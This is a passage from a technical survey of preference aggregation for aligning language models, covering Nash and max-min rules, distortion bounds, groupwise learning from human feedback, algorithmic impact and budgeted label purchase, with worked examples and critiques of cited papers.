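| 0, 1 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 0, 4 | 0% | 50% | 67% |

The Nash rule does not depend on units, so a party that barely cares has as much influence as one that cares a lot. If the set of achievable results is convex, the rule also guarantees each of $M$ parties at least $1/M$ of its largest possible gain. The utilitarian rule needs no zero point and guarantees nothing to any single party. The max-min column uses the same comparison of gains as the section on MaxMin-RLHF, and this comparison favors the party with little to gain.

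Using the least-liked response as the zero point lets a response that no policy would ever use change the outcome. For example, adding such a response C to the middle row, with a reward of −3 for party 1 and 0 for party 2, makes party 1 appear 3 units better off under both A and B. Nash and max-min then both switch to always producing B. Zhong and colleagues also allow the reward under a reference policy as the zero point. That is less sensitive to absurd responses, but with two directly opposed parties, max-min then stays at the reference policy. As in MaxMin-RLHF, a party that is indifferent between all responses can also fix the minimum at zero, and here it fixes the product at zero too.

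#### What the method needs from the data

With $n$ choices per party, $d$ features and $r$ shared dimensions, the error in each party's reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n} + \frac{d r^2 \log d + r\log(M/\delta)}{Mn}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Separate fits would give $\sqrt{d/n}$. Sharing helps most when there are many parties. With 4,096 features, 8 shared dimensions and 1,000 parties, it reduces the number of choices needed from each party by a bit less than half, ignoring constants.

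The utilitarian rule needs data that cover the best policy's responses. The Nash and max-min rules also need data on each party's least-liked responses, which set the zero points. Annotators would therefore have to compare responses that no developer wants the model to produce.

The 2024 max-min objective takes the minimum separately for each prompt and then averages. If two parties disagree on two equally common prompts, letting each have its way on one of them does not raise the objective. A 2026 revision averages over prompts first, so this compromise does raise it. The revision also stops subtracting $R_m^0$, so the definition of the features sets the zero point unless something else does. In the revision's simulation with 24 parties, the Nash method did better than fitting one pooled reward, including when judged by total welfare or by the worst-off party. The simulated preferences came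 from a model that satisfies the revision's assumptions.

#### An example that depends on noise

To show why one pooled reward fails, Zhong and colleagues imagine a population split into two halves that value three responses, A, B and C, differently. If we set the small difference in their example to 0.1, one half values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, and the other half values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. C is the best compromise. They state that pooled choices cannot distinguish the three responses, so a policy trained on those choices would choose at random.

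That is true if people always choose the response they like better, because every response then wins half its comparisons, but it is false under the Bradley–Terry model that the paper assumes. In that model, people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so the comparisons contain some information about strength of preference even when nobody knows who made which choice. People who value A and C almost equally choose between them almost at random, while people who value C much more choose it 71% of the time. C therefore beats A in 59% of the pooled comparisons, and the pooled reward correctly favors C.

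### Distortion: what pairwise choices hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much they reveal. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(y) - u(y')))$. The parameter $b$, which is the same for everyone, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. If $W(\pi)$ is the average utility of all users under policy $\pi$, the distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all populations, of

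$$\frac{\max_{\pi^*} W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method learns from choices alone. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had. Where there is a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the best policy has to respect it too.

If each user made many choices, a developer could estimate that user's utilities. With one choice per user, the data can lose all information about how strongly users prefer one response to another. Suppose $b = 5$, and about 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses A over any other response 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also ties. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20 and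 the others have 0.08. No method can identify A from such data, so with many responses to choose from, the distortion is about 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this is as bad as it gets for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Despite the name, this method has nothing to do with Nash's bargaining solution. It finds a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Their proof bounds the choice probability by straight lines. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

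$$2\sigma(b(u-v)) - 1 \le 2b\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell_b v\right), \qquad \ell_b = \frac{\sigma(b) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{b}.$$

Let $u$ come from the learned policy and $v$ from the best one, and average over users. The left side cannot be negative, because the best policy does not beat the learned one on average. So $W(\pi)/4 \ge \ell_b W(\pi^*)$, and the distortion is at most

$$\frac{1}{4\ell_b} = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^b+1}{e^b-1}.$$

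| $b$ | How often a user chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The factor is worse when people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better response doesn't reveal whether it is slightly or vastly better.

Ordinary RLHF can do much worse than NLHF once a KL limit applies. In a version of their example with $b = 10$ (the numbers are original), nearly everyone values responses A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1, while one user in 5,000 values them at 0, 1 and 0. Almost all the comparisons involve C, so the fitted rewards of A and B depend on how often each one beats C. B beats C slightly more often because of the minority. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit rules C out, and RLHF then chooses B over A. Average utility is 0.0002 instead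 of 0.1, a distortion of about 500.

This requires comparisons that look nothing like the reference policy's own output. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) cites a newer result by Oko and colleagues for the more natural case, in which both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy. If the developer also clips extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $b$, as NLHF's does.

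### Each group against its own best lottery

A policy can have low distortion for the population as a whole but high distortion for a subgroup. Brodkey and colleagues therefore compute the distortion ratio for each group separately. They consider one prompt with $m$ fixed responses and call a probability distribution over these responses a lottery. The developer names $K$ groups in advance, and a user can belong to several. The policy takes a user's group memberships as input and may assign different lotteries to different users. The benchmark for a group is the single lottery that would give its members the highest average utility, chosen with full knowledge of those utilities.

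For groups that do not overlap, the developer could run NLHF on each. With overlapping groups, someone who is both a parent and a coffee expert can still get only one lottery. Training a separate lottery for every combination of memberships would avoid the clash, but six groups can have up to 63 combinations and many would contain few people. The algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group and repeats three steps:

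1. Draw a user and mix the lotteries of that user's groups according to the groups' weights.
2. Ask the user to choose between two responses, one drawn from this mixture and the other at random.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery toward responses that did well, and raise the group's weight if its lottery looks better than the mixture.

The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. With high probability, no fixed lottery then beats it, within any named group, by an average margin (wins minus losses) of more than

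$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)H}{Tp_k}} + \frac{8(m-1)H}{Tp_k}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of users, $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of them, and $H$ grows with the KL limit and the logarithm of the number of groups. As $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks, the straight-line argument applies within every group, and each group's distortion bound approaches the factor that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor if the group labels are unrelated to people's preferences.

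Informative labels allow a stronger bound. Suppose $b = 5$ and a group's members would average 0.80 if each got a personal favorite. The best single lottery gives them 0.75. Brodkey and colleagues' bound for such groups limits distortion to 1.11, while the general factor is 2.53. If all members share a favorite that the KL limit permits, the bound approaches 1.

A group-conditioned policy can have a distortion below 1. In the example with the hidden minority, the best single lottery always produces A and gives an average utility of 0.20. A policy conditioned on minority membership would give A to the minority and something else to the rest, for an average of 0.28. Its distortion for the whole population would be 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71.

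The inverse of distortion is a kind of relative improvement, measured from a baseline at which everyone has zero utility. Distortion therefore depends on where zero is set. A group that values two responses at 0.9 and 1 has a distortion of at most 1.11, even if it always gets the worse one. If it valued them at 0 and 0.1, its choices would be the same, but always getting the worse one would make its distortion infinite. Using a shared parameter $b$ also assumes that consistency means the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the section on MaxMin-RLHF.

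### Coffee ratings and synthetic ratings

The main experiment used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. After setting some ratings aside to help choose the groups, Brodkey and colleagues had 3,369 respondents. One of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were overlapping groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The learner received one simulated choice per respondent, and the researchers measured welfare with ratings from people outside the training data.

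In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, in the role of sixteen different personas. The table gives the distortion of the worst-off group, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffee | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

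GLHF beat NLHF on coffee by 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. The second row shows that most of this gain comes from knowing the groups. But serving coffees at random did better for the worst-off group than either method that ignored groups, because both methods raised average welfare at the expense of several subgroups. GLHF beat random serving by only 0.04. Random serving did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

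The theory explains little of this. The simulated respondents always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite $b$ and an infinite limiting factor. GLHF's 1.08 matches the factor at $b = 1$ only by coincidence. At $b = 4$, where the factor is 2.07, GLHF's worst-group distortion on coffee was 1.09. The sample was also far too small for the guarantee. With about 3,000 training respondents, $\varepsilon_k$ exceeds 1, the largest possible margin, for a group that contains half of them. Reducing $\varepsilon_k$ to 0.1 for a group with 20% of users would take nearly a million users.

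Two design choices may make the results look better than they are. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgment, after some exposure to the data. The KL limit also kept every lottery, including the benchmarks, from serving any one coffee more than about 73% of the time, so a distortion near 1 does not mean that people usually got their favorite.

### When groups need not share a policy

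Max-min alignment assumes that all groups must share one behavior, which is often untrue for a chatbot that answers users one at a time. A model that is given the user's group, as in group robust preference optimization, can give each group its own ideal responses. Nobody then has to compare units of reward between groups.

Overlap between groups does not reintroduce the conflict. Suppose each combination of memberships gets the response that suits it best. No single lottery could do better for any combination, so none could do better for a group, which is made up of these combinations. With enough data, every named group can match or beat its own benchmark at the same time. The worst-group loss of Ramesh and colleagues does not guarantee this, even though their policy also conditions on the group.

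The argument has limits even for private conversations. It covers one prompt and a short list of responses, whereas in a language model the groups still compete for shared parameters. Groups defined by attributes such as age and gender also predict tastes only loosely, and a guarantee for a group does not extend to members with unusual tastes. Some questions also have one correct answer, regardless of what a group would prefer to read.

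A real conflict remains when one decision applies to everyone. A hospital can't allocate a kidney by a different rule for each person who has an opinion about it, and a platform's moderation rule applies both to those who post and to those who read. Even a private answer can affect others, for example if it helps the user harass someone. In these cases the people affected need a shared choice, and the questions about starting points and units apply again.

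### Choices that affect everyone

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such choices and measure each person's welfare relative to a coin flip between the two options in every decision. If utilities are linear in some features of the outcome, a single vector $\psi$, the model's impact, summarizes everything the model does. Person $n$'s welfare is $\theta_n^\top \psi$, where $\theta_n$ describes that person's preferences. The set of achievable impacts is convex, so maximizing total welfare is a linear problem, even though welfare is not linear in the model's parameters.

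This makes it easy to compute how the best-off and worst-off people do under different rules. Suppose one decision affects three people. Person 1 prefers option A by 4 units, and persons 2 and 3 prefer option B by 1 unit each. The example is original, but the rules are among those the paper covers:

| Rule | Probability of A | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 100% | +2 | −0.5 |
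| The same, but nobody may lose more than 0.25 | 75% | +1 | −0.25 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | 33% | −0.67 | +0.17 |
| Majority vote | 0% | −2 | +0.5 |

Max-min chooses by coin flip here. Two people with exactly opposite preferences always produce this result on whatever they disagree about, because one person's gain over the coin flip is the other's loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat max-min as a special case of limiting harm. A looser limit, as in the second row, lets the model act when one side has much more at stake.

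However, any rule that responds to intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate. If person 2 claimed to prefer B by 4 units, the rule in the first row would switch to B. Majority voting on each decision and following a randomly chosen person are both strategyproof, meaning nobody can benefit from misreporting. Ordinary RLHF with anonymous annotators becomes the random-person rule in the special case where choices contain no noise and each annotator provides an equal share of the labels on every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

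### Whose feedback to collect

Groups that do not share a policy still compete for the developer's budget, since human feedback costs money. In Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, a language model predicts what each person would choose, and the developer buys real answers for only some of the comparisons. The utility $U_i$ of person $i$ is one minus the average squared error of that person's labels, counting purchased labels as free of error. The method buys one label at a time, always the one that adds most to social welfare. The value of a label is roughly

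$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\, w_i\, (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the expected error that buying person $i$'s label on comparison $j$ would remove, $M$ is now the number of comparisons per person, and $w_i$ is a weight for people whom the developer wants to prioritize. At $\rho = 1$ the method maximizes average label quality. As $\rho$ falls, people with poor labels count for more, and if a single best max-min allocation exists, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it.

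The experiments used $\rho = -5$ and doubled the weight of a target group. At that setting, the same reduction in error counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9, so low utility can outweigh membership in the target group.

When labels were purchased for 20% of comparisons, policies recovered 75% to 86% of the average difference in predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. That is a large saving, but the "human" answers in these training experiments came from a dataset of synthetic personas, and real people would probably be harder to predict and less consistent.

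At a negative $\rho$, the method also spends more of the budget on people who choose inconsistently, even when their labels contain nothing to learn. If someone chooses at random and the model correctly predicts a 50% chance every time, the average squared error is still 0.25, which gives a utility of 0.75. Someone who chooses the same way 99% of the time, and whose choices the model predicts equally well, has a utility of 0.99, so the random chooser looks worse off. Ding and colleagues could avoid this by subtracting the error that remains under the best possible prediction, as the regret rule does, but they would first have to estimate that error from the few labels they have.
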